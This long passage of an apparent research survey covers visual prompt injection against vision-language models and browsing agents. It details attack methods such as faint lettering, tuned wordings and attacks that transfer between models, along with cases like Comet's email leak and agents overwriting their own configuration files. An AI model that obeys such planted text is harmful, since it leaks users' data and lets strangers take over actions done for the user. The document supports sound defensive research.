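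The height of each plateau reflects something other than eyesight. GPT-4o can read 20-pixel text without difficulty, but it complied with fewer than 8% of the requests at that size, while Mistral-Large-3 complied with almost three quarters. If a model cannot obey an instruction it has not read, the attack success rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}).$$

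A low rate can reflect either difficulty reading the text or unwillingness to answer. A high rate is more informative, because the model must have read the text at least that often. Comparing each model with its own best result partly corrects for differences in willingness. At 8 pixels, Mistral-Large-3 reached 90% of its peak and Qwen3-VL-4B 85%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o reached only about half of theirs. This comparison is still a rough measure of reading, since a model may answer a request it has only partly read.

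*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections in which the planted text competes with a question from the user. For each of 100 scanned documents, the model was given an ordinary question about the contents and a tool, such as one for transferring money, that it was to use only if the user's request required it. The attack was a visible line of text across the top of the page. It succeeded only if the model called the tool with exactly the function name and arguments that the attacker had chosen. A second language model used the target model's replies to revise the line, trying up to 1,600 versions per document.

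The standard form of the attack used the largest letters that fit the whole sentence on one line. It succeeded on 47% of the documents against Claude Opus 4.7, 47% against GPT-5.5 and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then tried fixed font sizes.

| Font size | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 px | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 px | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 px | 12% | 34% | 71% |
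| 16 px | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 24 px | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Fitted to one line | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Gemini's rate shows no clear trend, and with 100 documents per setting, differences of several points could be chance. Claude's rate kept rising, from 12% at 12 pixels to 32% at 24 pixels, at sizes well above what models need to copy text. Opus 4.7 was not in Vohra and Xu's eye-chart test, but the Claude models that were tested read capitals under 5 pixels tall when the service did not shrink the image. The increase is therefore hard to explain by legibility alone, and larger text may simply influence the model more.

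Moving the line to the middle of the page lowered the attack's success rate to 18% against Claude Opus 4.7 and to zero against GPT-5.5. Some of that drop could come from the line overlapping the document's own words, but the letters were no smaller or fainter.

Another possible reason is that a model needs more pixels to use text than to recognize it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested this on questions that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B could answer correctly when given the material as text. When the material was an image with characters 15 pixels high, the model recognized the text 86% of the time but answered correctly only 64% of the time, rising to 81% at 24 pixels. Larger versions of the model recognized more of the text, but the gap between recognition and use did not shrink. If planted instructions behave like these questions, a model could transcribe a small instruction accurately and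 still be unlikely to act on it.

### Faint text

*Reading Between the Pixels* tested contrast alone once, by halving the contrast of its black-on-white pictures at a font size of 20 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 18.0% to 14.9% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 43.4% to 41.7%, while GPT-4o's and Mistral-Large-3's rose by one or two points. These changes are no larger than the noise in the experiment. Two runs of the unaltered 20-pixel pictures, one for each part of the study, differed by 0.7 to 4.8 points.

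In any case, the test is weak evidence about hidden text, because half the difference between black and white is still about 128 levels, whereas Zhu's hidden lettering differed from its background by 8 to 32.

Chen and colleagues went much further, putting the injected line on a strip of background color and changing the strip from solid black to a shade that nearly matched the page. They kept the letters the same color throughout. They do not name that color, but it must have been light, since black gave the highest contrast. The ratios in the table are estimates that assume pure white letters and treat the published background values as gray levels.

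| Background value | Estimated contrast ratio | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 21:1 | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 102 | 5.7:1 | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 128 | 3.9:1 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| 178 | 2.1:1 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 1.7:1 | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| 238 | 1.2:1 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Gemini's result is the clearest sign here that a recent commercial model can read very faint text. It had to read the line to produce the exact tool call, so it read the line in at least 77% of the documents at the lowest contrast. If the estimate is right, those letters were about 17 levels lighter than the strip, a Michelson contrast of around 7%, and a person could easily overlook them.

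Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may have seen the line even when the attack's success rate was zero. Claude's rate had already dropped to zero at about 2.1:1, which is stronger contrast than in any of Zhu's pictures, and the older open model that Zhu tested could read those. More likely, Claude read the line but treated it differently. White letters on a black strip look like a notice placed on top of the document, and as the strip fades, the line looks more like part of the page. The experiment changed legibility and appearance together, so it cannot separate their effects. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In addition, Chen and colleagues developed the attack for the black strip and then varied its contrast.

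A cleaner experiment would ask models to copy out text at a series of contrast ratios, with no instruction in the text to obey. The eye-chart tests did not do this, since Vohra and Xu used only black on white and Tang and Shin varied only size. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It sorted lines from a collection of old Lakota and English documents by Weber contrast, the difference in luminance between ink and paper divided by the luminance of the paper. Models without special training made fewer errors on the low-contrast lines than on the others, because more of the low-contrast lines were in English. But that group included everything up to a Weber contrast of 0.58, or about 41% Michelson contrast, which a person can read without effort, so the result has little bearing on text at 3% or 7%.

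### Two texts in the same place

People can sometimes read text that models miss. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used a font that draws two letters in every position, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They made 300 images, each with one phrase in outline and another of the same length in shading, and showed them to ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

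At 512 by 512 pixels, the people read both phrases completely in 96% of the images. When asked only to transcribe all the text, the models read the outlined phrase in 80% to 99% of the images and never got the shaded one right. When given a longer prompt saying that there were two phrases and how to find the second, no model got more than 1% of the shaded phrases right. Several models returned a second phrase, but it usually had nothing to do with the image. Occasionally they got a few letters right and filled in the rest.

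Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The thin outlines vanished, so neither the people nor the models could read them, but the models read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of the images. They could evidently recognize the soft letters, but not when sharp ones overlapped them. İncidelen and colleagues did not vary the contrast or test the shaded layer alone at full size, so the models' failure at that size could be due to the softness of the shading, its faintness, or competition from the outlines.

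A model can transcribe one phrase in an image almost perfectly and omit another that is just as legible to a person. The same image file can also show different messages at different sizes, so the service's resizing rules can determine which one the model reads.

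## Why models read some hidden instructions without obeying them

A low attack success rate can mean a model did not read the planted text, or that it read the text but treated it as part of the picture. The difference matters to defenders because a model that missed the text might read it in a sharper copy, while one that read and ignored it might obey a different wording. To tell the two apart, researchers have compared how models respond to the same instruction as text and as an image, and have asked models to transcribe instructions they did not obey.

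### The modality gap

The modality gap is the difference in attack success between an instruction given as text and the same instruction given as an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* writes it as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{image}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{text}},$$

so a negative value means that the attack works better as text. The table gives the results for its 1,000 harmful requests. The image column shows each model's highest rate at any of the twelve font sizes, so illegible letters should explain little of the difference.

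| Model | As text | As an image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 |

Because these were jailbreaks, the gap also reflects how readily each model refuses harmful requests, and it varies with the style of the request. Almost a quarter of the requests used GCG, in which a program adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to break down the model's refusal. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these as text and 4.9% as images. With ordinary prose jailbreaks, its rate fell only from 10.1% to 2.2%. The GCG strings may stop working as images because they depend on exact text tokens. But Qwen3-VL-4B complied with them about equally often in both forms, so that can't be the whole explanation.

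A model may also ignore text in an image because it is bad at following instructions. In a preliminary test, Zhu wrote a plainly visible instruction on a picture of a tiger, telling the model to say hello instead of describing the picture. Every model could report the words when asked, but only the largest ones followed the instruction. The test used only one picture and older models.

Zhang and colleagues tested six recent models with 21 pairs of harmless, incompatible instructions, such as to reply in French or in German. When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction came as text or as an image. When it received one instruction as text and the other as an image, it favored the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the text as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as likely.

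### One instruction in 191 documents

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of text and page images. They took 191 English documents with questions from a public benchmark, including research papers and sets of passages that a reader has to combine. They planted the same instruction in a text version of each document and in a version rendered as page images. In the system prompt, they told the model to treat the document as untrusted, and they always gave the user's question as text.

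The planted instruction was one of three types. "Append" was an instruction to answer the question and add a marker on a new line. "Format" was an instruction to reply with a single line containing the marker, a vertical bar and the answer. "Replace" was an instruction to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. Each pair of figures in the table shows the success rate with text, then with page images.

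| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

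Every model obeyed append and format instructions less often when they were rendered as images. But Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 77.96% of the replacement instructions in images, even though replacing the answer seems like the most drastic of the three requests. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, obeying about half of the append and format instructions in images and almost none of the replacement instructions. A test that used only one kind of instruction would have ranked these two models wrongly. Haiku's rates of zero are weak evidence about the effect of images, because it rarely obeyed the instructions as text either.

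On the 46 documents where Qwen answered perfectly in both versions, it appended the marker 72.39% of the time with text and 3.37% with images, so poor reading of the pages doesn't explain its low append rate with images.

### Transcribing an instruction and ignoring it

Liu and colleagues then tested directly whether three of the models could read the planted passage. In one test, the models had to copy out the passage without following it. In another, they had to identify which operation it requested and return the exact marker or phrase. The table compares these results with how often each model obeyed the same instructions in page images while answering an ordinary question.

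| Model | Instruction | Transcribed | Identified | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| | Format | 97.8% | 93.3% | 57.8% |
| | Replace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Append | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0% |
| | Format | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0% |
| | Replace | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Append | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| | Format | 72.0% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
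| | Replace | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% |

Gemini's replacement results are the clearest case of reading without obeying, because it identified nearly every instruction and followed none. GPT-5-nano's lower scores may partly reflect reading errors, but it identified more than half of the instructions of each kind and followed almost none.

A model can read the text and still score low on these tests. When Qwen received the replacement instruction as text and had to copy it out, it carried out the instruction instead in 89 of 90 cases, which counted as failures to transcribe.

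Permission from the user also changed how models responded to identical pages. When the user's message allowed the model to do what the document requested, without repeating the request, Gemini complied every time with both text and images. Qwen's compliance with image instructions also rose sharply. With permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly all the text instructions but far fewer of those in images. It may have been unable to read some of the image instructions, or it may give them less weight even when the user approves.

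### Transcripts bring the instruction back

For the append and format instructions, Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen's page images with OCR transcripts of the same pages. Qwen obeyed 1.11% of the instructions in the images, 41.80% in the transcripts and 70.96% in the original text. The transcripts contained recognition errors, but correcting the errors in the planted passage raised the rate by only 3.33 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The recognition errors mostly damaged the exact spelling of the marker.

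Adding OCR to an assistant could therefore make it less safe. If the program passes the transcript to the model as ordinary text, the model may treat an instruction it would have ignored in the picture much like typed text. Using OCR only to check for hidden instructions avoids this problem, provided the assistant never receives the transcript.

Stored memories probably carry the same risk. If an assistant ignores a planted sentence in a screenshot but copies it into a note, it later reads the sentence as text, perhaps with no sign that it came from a picture. Liu and colleagues did not test memory, and they ran the transcript comparison on one small open model, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown.

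### Wording, placement and repeated attempts

A model that ignores one hidden instruction may obey a better one. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the planted text supplied the exact output the attacker wanted than when it described the task. On first attempts, before any tuning, supplying the output raised the average success rate for unauthorized tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7%. They suggest that the model can then follow the planted text without abandoning the user's request.

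Liu and colleagues saw similar effects. Replacement instructions worked 18 to 30 points better when they repeated the user's question than when they were generic. Printing a format instruction twice in the same place raised its success in images by 24.44 points, but repetition hardly helped append instructions. Qwen almost always ignored append and format instructions in images when they were inside the document, but it obeyed most of them when the researchers moved them to a separate page and reworded them to mention the question.

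They also allowed the attacker several attempts. For each operation, they wrote 16 versions of the instruction, ranked them on 30 documents, and tried the best ones in order on 60 others. After one attempt, Qwen's append rate was 37.37 points lower with images than with text. After eight attempts, the gap was 3.33 points, and the format attack had succeeded on every document with both images and text. Gemini's gaps for append and format also nearly closed, but it still resisted replacement. GPT-5-nano remained significantly harder to attack through images than through text for all three operations.

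An attacker who plants text on a public page may get one attempt with each visitor rather than eight. But if the attacker can buy access to the same model, they can make their failed attempts in private.

### Where the instruction sits inside the model

Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could change its internal computation. They ran the model on each document twice, once with the command and once with a neutral description of the command, and recorded the vectors at the planted passage. Adding the difference between them to the neutral run could make the model perform any of the three operations, although no command was present. Random changes of the same size did not, and neither did adding the same difference elsewhere in the document. The effect was weaker with images than with text.

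They then blocked the rest of the model from drawing on the positions that contained the passage. On 48 documents, this cut the success rate of text commands from 90.6% (append) and 83.3% (format) to zero. The rate for image commands barely changed, falling from 53.1% to 46.9% (append) and from 79.2% to 76.0% (format). Image commands stopped working only when the researchers blocked the whole page.

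The vision encoder lets image patches exchange information before the language model receives any visual tokens, so tokens from other parts of the page can also carry a hidden command. A defense that finds suspicious lettering and discards only the tokens at that spot would therefore probably fail. The defense would have to change the pixels before the encoder processes them.

These experiments show where an image command is stored in one model, but they do not explain why models obey images less.

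### How training could produce the gap

Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suspect that models read some hidden instructions without obeying them because of how developers train them. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with written examples, whereas images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. A model could learn from this to expect commands in text and to treat images only as information.

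Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing four open models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, training raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% with text but only from 0% to 4.8% with images. The other models also became more vulnerable through text than through images. But InternVL3.5-38B already had rates of 50.0% with text and 2.4% with images before training, so instruction training cannot be the only cause of the gap between text and images.

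A further experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers rendered 12,379 harmless prompts as images and trained three open models to answer them. Although none of the prompts contained an attack, the success rates of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The researchers did not train comparison models on the same prompts as text, so some of the increase may come from more instruction training in general.

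If this explanation is right, developers could shrink the gap unintentionally. They have reasons to train models to act on what they see, because they want better screenshot agents, and Zhang and colleagues expect such training to reduce the protection.

### Turning text into pictures on purpose

Zhang and colleagues use the gap in a defense called Pictionary. A program renders every untrusted document or tool result as an image, while the system prompt and the user's request stay as text. They tested ten models on two benchmarks, DirectInject and AgentDojo. DirectInject hides requests for unauthorized tool calls in documents such as resumes and emails. AgentDojo simulates an agent that uses banking, travel and office tools, and places an injection in a tool's output.

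Rendering never raised the success rate of the seven fixed attack templates. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.3 still obeyed in 64.3% of cases, down from 100%.

The adaptive test was much harder. It combined attacks from two automated methods with attacks from seven professional red teamers, who worked 144 hours in total. Many of the attacks were designed for images. The researchers replayed the whole collection on AgentDojo's banking tasks and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked.

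| Model | Text | Rendered as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Haiku's improvement is impressive, but the researchers had given it a system prompt that discouraged it from asking for clarification. Under the default prompt, no attacks succeeded in its reported trials. The strongest models barely improved. With only about 45 combinations of task and attack goal, the small decreases for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each amount to about one combination.

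Reading everything as images also has drawbacks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, success rates fell by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Kimi-K2.6. Code edits must match the existing file exactly, and the share of Haiku's edits that failed because it miscopied the original line rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Performance on customer-service tasks fell much less, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The cost of running the models rose by about 26% to 55%.

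Zhang and colleagues conclude that rendering consistently reduces attacks while largely preserving usefulness, but the results of Liu and colleagues narrow that claim. Zhang and colleagues counted only unauthorized actions, and Qwen's high replacement rate shows that an attacker may still control what the user reads. Liu and colleagues also found that Qwen did almost as well with images as with text on the benchmark's original questions, but on questions that required two separate pieces of evidence, its score with images fell to 62% of its score with text. On the same questions, four of the other five models lost little or nothing, and GPT-5-nano lost about a tenth.

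Both sets of results support using rendering as one layer of defense for some models, but not as the only one. Rendering also doesn't protect against text that is already in a picture.

### Making a model unable to read

Another approach is to stop the model from reading text in images at all. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. CLIP can mistake a dog for a banana if someone sticks a note with the word "banana" on the picture. The researchers ranked CLIP's attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the image, by how strongly they focused on areas with lettering. They then switched heads off in that order, keeping a change only if it made CLIP more resistant to misleading labels. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point.

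Disabling 4.5% to 10.1% of the attention heads raised accuracy on mislabeled pictures by up to 31 points, depending on the model and the set of pictures. This suits a classifier that examines skin lesions, where words in the photograph have no diagnostic value. But the altered models also scored 8 to 30 points lower on a word-recognition test, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using them where reading is useful, as it is for an assistant that has to read invoices, error messages and buttons.

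The method may not work on such assistants. It removes lettering from the single vector that CLIP uses to summarize an image, but many vision-language models also receive the vectors for individual patches, which can still encode the words.

Assistants also need to obey some of the text they see. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as planners for household robots and image editors. Some pictures contained useful notices, such as a warning that a microwave was out of order, and others contained misleading instructions. The models read the text well, but it often influenced fewer than 10% of their decisions. Models with better spatial perception reacted more to the text, but they followed misleading instructions more readily than helpful warnings.

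### Whether faint instructions get the same treatment

Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Reading Between the Pixels* all used ordinary legible text in their comparisons, mostly black on white. Their results show that a model can read an instruction and ignore it, but not how often this happens when the text differs from its background by only a few brightness levels. Faint letters might influence the model less because they look like part of the background, or they might influence it as much as bold ones once it has recognized the words.

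Zhu's main experiment shows that a model can obey hidden text even when it is faint. Llava-Next-72B gave the planted answer 37.6% of the time when the picture contained eight copies of text only 8 levels from the background. Zhu did not ask the model to transcribe this text, so it is unclear how often it failed to give the planted answer because it could not read the text.

Because a model can read an instruction without obeying it, tests of image filters are harder to interpret. If blurring a picture stops an attack, the blur may have erased the words, or it may have left them readable but less persuasive. In the second case, a different wording could still succeed. A researcher can tell the two apart by also asking the model to transcribe the blurred picture.

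## What happens when a browsing agent reads hidden text

A chatbot that obeys a hidden instruction usually gives a bad answer. A browsing agent can also open pages, read email and submit forms, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. In October 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib showed that faint text in a picture could trigger such actions in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

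### A screenshot in Comet

Comet's assistant works in a panel beside the web page, and users can take a screenshot of the page and ask about it. In Chaikin and Sahib's published example, the page showed a photograph of a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. The picture also contained an instruction in faint light blue letters, which a person would probably not notice against the yellow.

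The screenshot captured the letters, and according to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet then recognized the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The instruction was to open the user's Perplexity account page, find the email address on it, and open a link to another website with that address added to the end of the link. The assistant did so using Comet's browser tools. Opening the link was enough to leak the address, because a website's owner can see which links visitors request.

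Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another site's data, a protection called the same-origin policy. It didn't help here because the assistant visited both sites as the user.

The text recognition step is an inference. Chaikin and Sahib suggested OCR as one possibility, but a vision-language model reading the pixels directly could have produced the same result.

Chaikin and Sahib showed that the attack could work on Comet as it was in October 2025, but not how faint the text could be. They did not report a success rate, the size of the letters or the exact colors. The attack also depended on the user taking a screenshot of the page with the hidden text, which isn't necessary when an agent takes its own screenshots as it browses.

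### Perplexity's response

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, told the company the next day that they would publish it, and released the details on October 21. They mention no fix or retest. Perplexity's security team published a post on prompt injection on October 22. PPC Land, a news site for marketers, quotes the team calling prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry" but quotes nothing from Perplexity about the screenshot flaw. It is therefore unclear whether Perplexity fixed that flaw. The company did announce a fix for an earlier flaw involving instructions in a page's text, which Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* had described in August 2025.

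Perplexity knew about the general problem of prompt injection before it launched Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a security test that Perplexity commissioned before the launch, in which four injection techniques could extract private information from Gmail.

Evoke Security (2025) lists several defenses in Comet, including classifiers that look for injections in images. Comet also asks the user to confirm actions such as sending an email, changing the calendar or placing an order. The screenshot attack needed none of those actions because it only opened pages. To stop this attack, a confirmation rule would have to cover links that carry personal data.

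Perplexity later released a detector, BrowseSafe. The Decoder reports that attacks in HTML comments were easier to detect than attacks in visible places such as page footers. This fits the concealment dilemma Barach describes.

### Fellou and Opera Neon

Chaikin and Sahib also tested two other AI browsers, and neither attack used text in an image.

| | Comet | Fellou | Opera Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
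| Where the instruction was | Faint letters in an image | Ordinary page text | Page element with zero opacity |
| Could the user see it? | Barely, if at all | Yes | No |
| What the user did | Took a screenshot and asked a question | Asked the browser to open the page | Asked for a summary of the page |
| What leaked | Email address from the Perplexity account | Title of the latest Gmail message | Email address from the Opera account |
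| Reported to the company | October 1, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | October 14, 2025 |
| Retest by Brave | None mentioned | None mentioned | Fix confirmed on October 21, 2025 |

Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated anything visible on the page as trusted. Chaikin and Sahib don't say which hiding methods it resisted. If it ignored invisible page elements, for example, it might still follow instructions written in faint letters in a photograph, because those letters are part of what the page displays.

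Chaikin and Sahib report in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that Neon's assistant processed a page's entire HTML, including an instruction in an element that the browser drew with zero opacity. The instruction would not have appeared in a screenshot, and a rule that filtered the HTML could have removed it.

Opera released a fix late on October 20, within hours of noticing the report, which its bug bounty system had rejected by mistake. The company could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time and rated the risk as low, partly because an attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and have them give the right command. Both points are reasonable, but if a thousand people had asked for a summary of such a page, a 10% success rate would have leaked about a hundred email addresses.

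### Which agents see which text

The difference between Comet and Neon comes from what each assistant received. Some agents read the page's code, some read only screenshots, and some read both. SeeAct, a research agent, first looks at a screenshot to decide what to do next, then uses the HTML to find the button or field it needs. An agent that reads both is exposed to text hidden in either the code or the screenshot.

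The attacker's options also depend on which part of the page they control. The table shows what is typical, although sites differ in what they let people upload.

| Who plants the text | What they control | What reaches an agent that reads code | What reaches an agent that reads screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | The whole page | All text, including invisible elements | Everything the browser draws, including faint lettering |
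| Advertiser | A picture in a fixed space | The picture's written description, if it has one | Any lettering in the picture, at its displayed size |
| Seller | Product photos and a description | The description | The description and any lettering in the photos |
| Commenter or sender of a message | Words, and sometimes an attached picture | The words | The words in the site's own font and color, and any lettering in the picture |

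A commenter usually cannot choose the color or size of the words in a comment, so they would most likely plant faint text in an uploaded picture. If the site shrinks the picture, tiny letters may be lost before the agent takes its screenshot. A site owner can avoid this by adjusting the lettering to the size at which the page displays it.

None of these people has to break into the site. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also assumes in its tests that the attacker uses ordinary access, such as a shop page or an email.

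### Agents that follow visible instructions

VPI-Bench measures how often agents carry out a planted task while working for a user. Its 306 test cases use copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three and in a message or an email on the other two. The text is plainly visible, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people would usually notice it, but they assume that the user has handed over the task and is not watching. The text is also in the page's HTML.

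The tests covered two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's software, which works from screenshots and can also open files and run commands. Browser-use agents ran on an open-source framework and could act only within the browser. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. The table gives both rates, with attempts first.

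| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | GPT-5, browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% / 31.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% / 36.7% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 84.2% |
| BBC News | 19.4% / 16.7% | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Messaging | 59.0% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 80.0% / 76.7% |
| Email | 38.5% / 37.2% | 41.7% / 36.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

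The two Claude columns differ in more than the input, so they don't show that screenshots are safer than page code. Anthropic's software had an additional defense against prompt injection, and the two kinds of agent had different test cases, about 219 for computer use and 87 for browser use. The browser-use results are also little evidence of how agents read pixels. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, attempted every planted task on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, so it must have found the instructions in the page's code.

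The user's task made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when the user asked for a summary of them. Cao and colleagues think that an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages. An attacker who hides text in a picture would have the same reason to match the instruction to what users usually ask agents to do on that page.

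Adding a warning about such attacks to the agents' system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others.

The models tested in VPI-Bench are now old, and newer ones resist its style of attack better. Chen and colleagues wrote VPI-Bench-style instructions on scanned documents to try to trigger exact tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 never made the call, GPT-5.5 made it 9% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it 18% of the time. The attack that Chen and colleagues designed themselves succeeded 47% to 85% of the time on the same models.

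An attacker on the open web often doesn't know the user's question or which model will read the page, which weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Chen and colleagues took lines tuned for one document and question and placed them on another document with a different question, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found that a little under half of the lines that had worked against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the other two models.

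### A manipulated picture in an advertising slot

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls only one picture on a trusted page, such as an advertisement or a product photo. The picture is about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 720p screenshot. The attack belongs with the pixel noise attacks because the picture contains no writing, faint or visible, but it uses an image generator to make the changes look natural.

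The program starts from the original picture, adds some random noise, and has the image generator redraw it in small steps. At each step, the program adjusts the picture to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, p, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the screenshot containing the picture, $p$ is the agent's prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the action that the attacker wants. The loss is low when the model considers those tokens likely. The program also makes small changes to the darkest 30% of the picture's pixels, where people are less likely to notice them.

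Dai and colleagues used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. In one example, the user wants to add a series to a watchlist, and the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advertisement. For comparison, they also put written instructions in the same space, using two common wordings. They tested SeeAct with four open models and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with one.

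| Agent and model | Written instruction, chosen action | MIRAGE, chosen action | MIRAGE, chosen action and correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0–17.2% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 20.2–22.7% | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 21.5–23.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 19.6–35.6% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL | 30.7–44.2% | 98.5% | Not separate |

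The results for written instructions are more relevant to hidden text than those for MIRAGE itself. They suggest that text in a small advertising slot can redirect these older open models in between about a sixth and almost half of cases. The researchers describe this text as explicit rather than hidden, so faint text would probably be no more effective.

MIRAGE's much higher rates depend on access to the model's internal calculations, which an attacker doesn't have for commercial models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. Each picture took about an hour to make. The researchers took each task's earlier actions from the recorded data, so the main tests measured whether the agent chose one bad action, not whether it completed a longer attack.

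Dai and colleagues tested whether people could spot the attack, which neither Zhu nor Nagaraja and colleagues did. They showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and one with a competing attack, and asked which looked malicious. The participants chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the study's results table, although the text gives the number as 8. The test shows that MIRAGE was less conspicuous than the competing attacks, but not that people would miss it, because every pair also contained an attack that might have been easier to see.

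Neither VPI-Bench nor MIRAGE measures how often agents act on faint text. The closest measurement is Chen and colleagues' contrast test, which used scanned documents instead of a browser.

### How one image can affect later sessions

An agent normally starts a new session without the screenshots from the last one. A planted instruction can still survive if the agent writes it into something that later sessions load, such as a memory entry or a configuration file. The instruction is then ordinary text, which models tend to follow more readily than text in an image, and it is stored where the agent treats it as part of the user's own notes or settings.

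Chen and colleagues tested this with configuration files. They simulated an OpenClaw assistant in a public Discord channel, where the attacker was an untrusted member who could send it messages and pictures. OpenClaw loads files such as TOOLS.md and USER.md into the system prompt each time it starts. The attacker wanted to make the assistant overwrite one of these files with a sentence permitting something it would otherwise not do, such as running commands from a particular website.

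There were 100 target actions. An attack succeeded only if the assistant wrote the exact text to the exact file and said nothing else in the channel, since a reply might have alerted someone. The system prompt told the assistant not to follow instructions in outside data, and the software put extra warnings around messages from strangers.

With text alone, the attack never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though a second model had revised the wording over 1,600 steps. With text and an image together, it succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and in all cases against Gemini.

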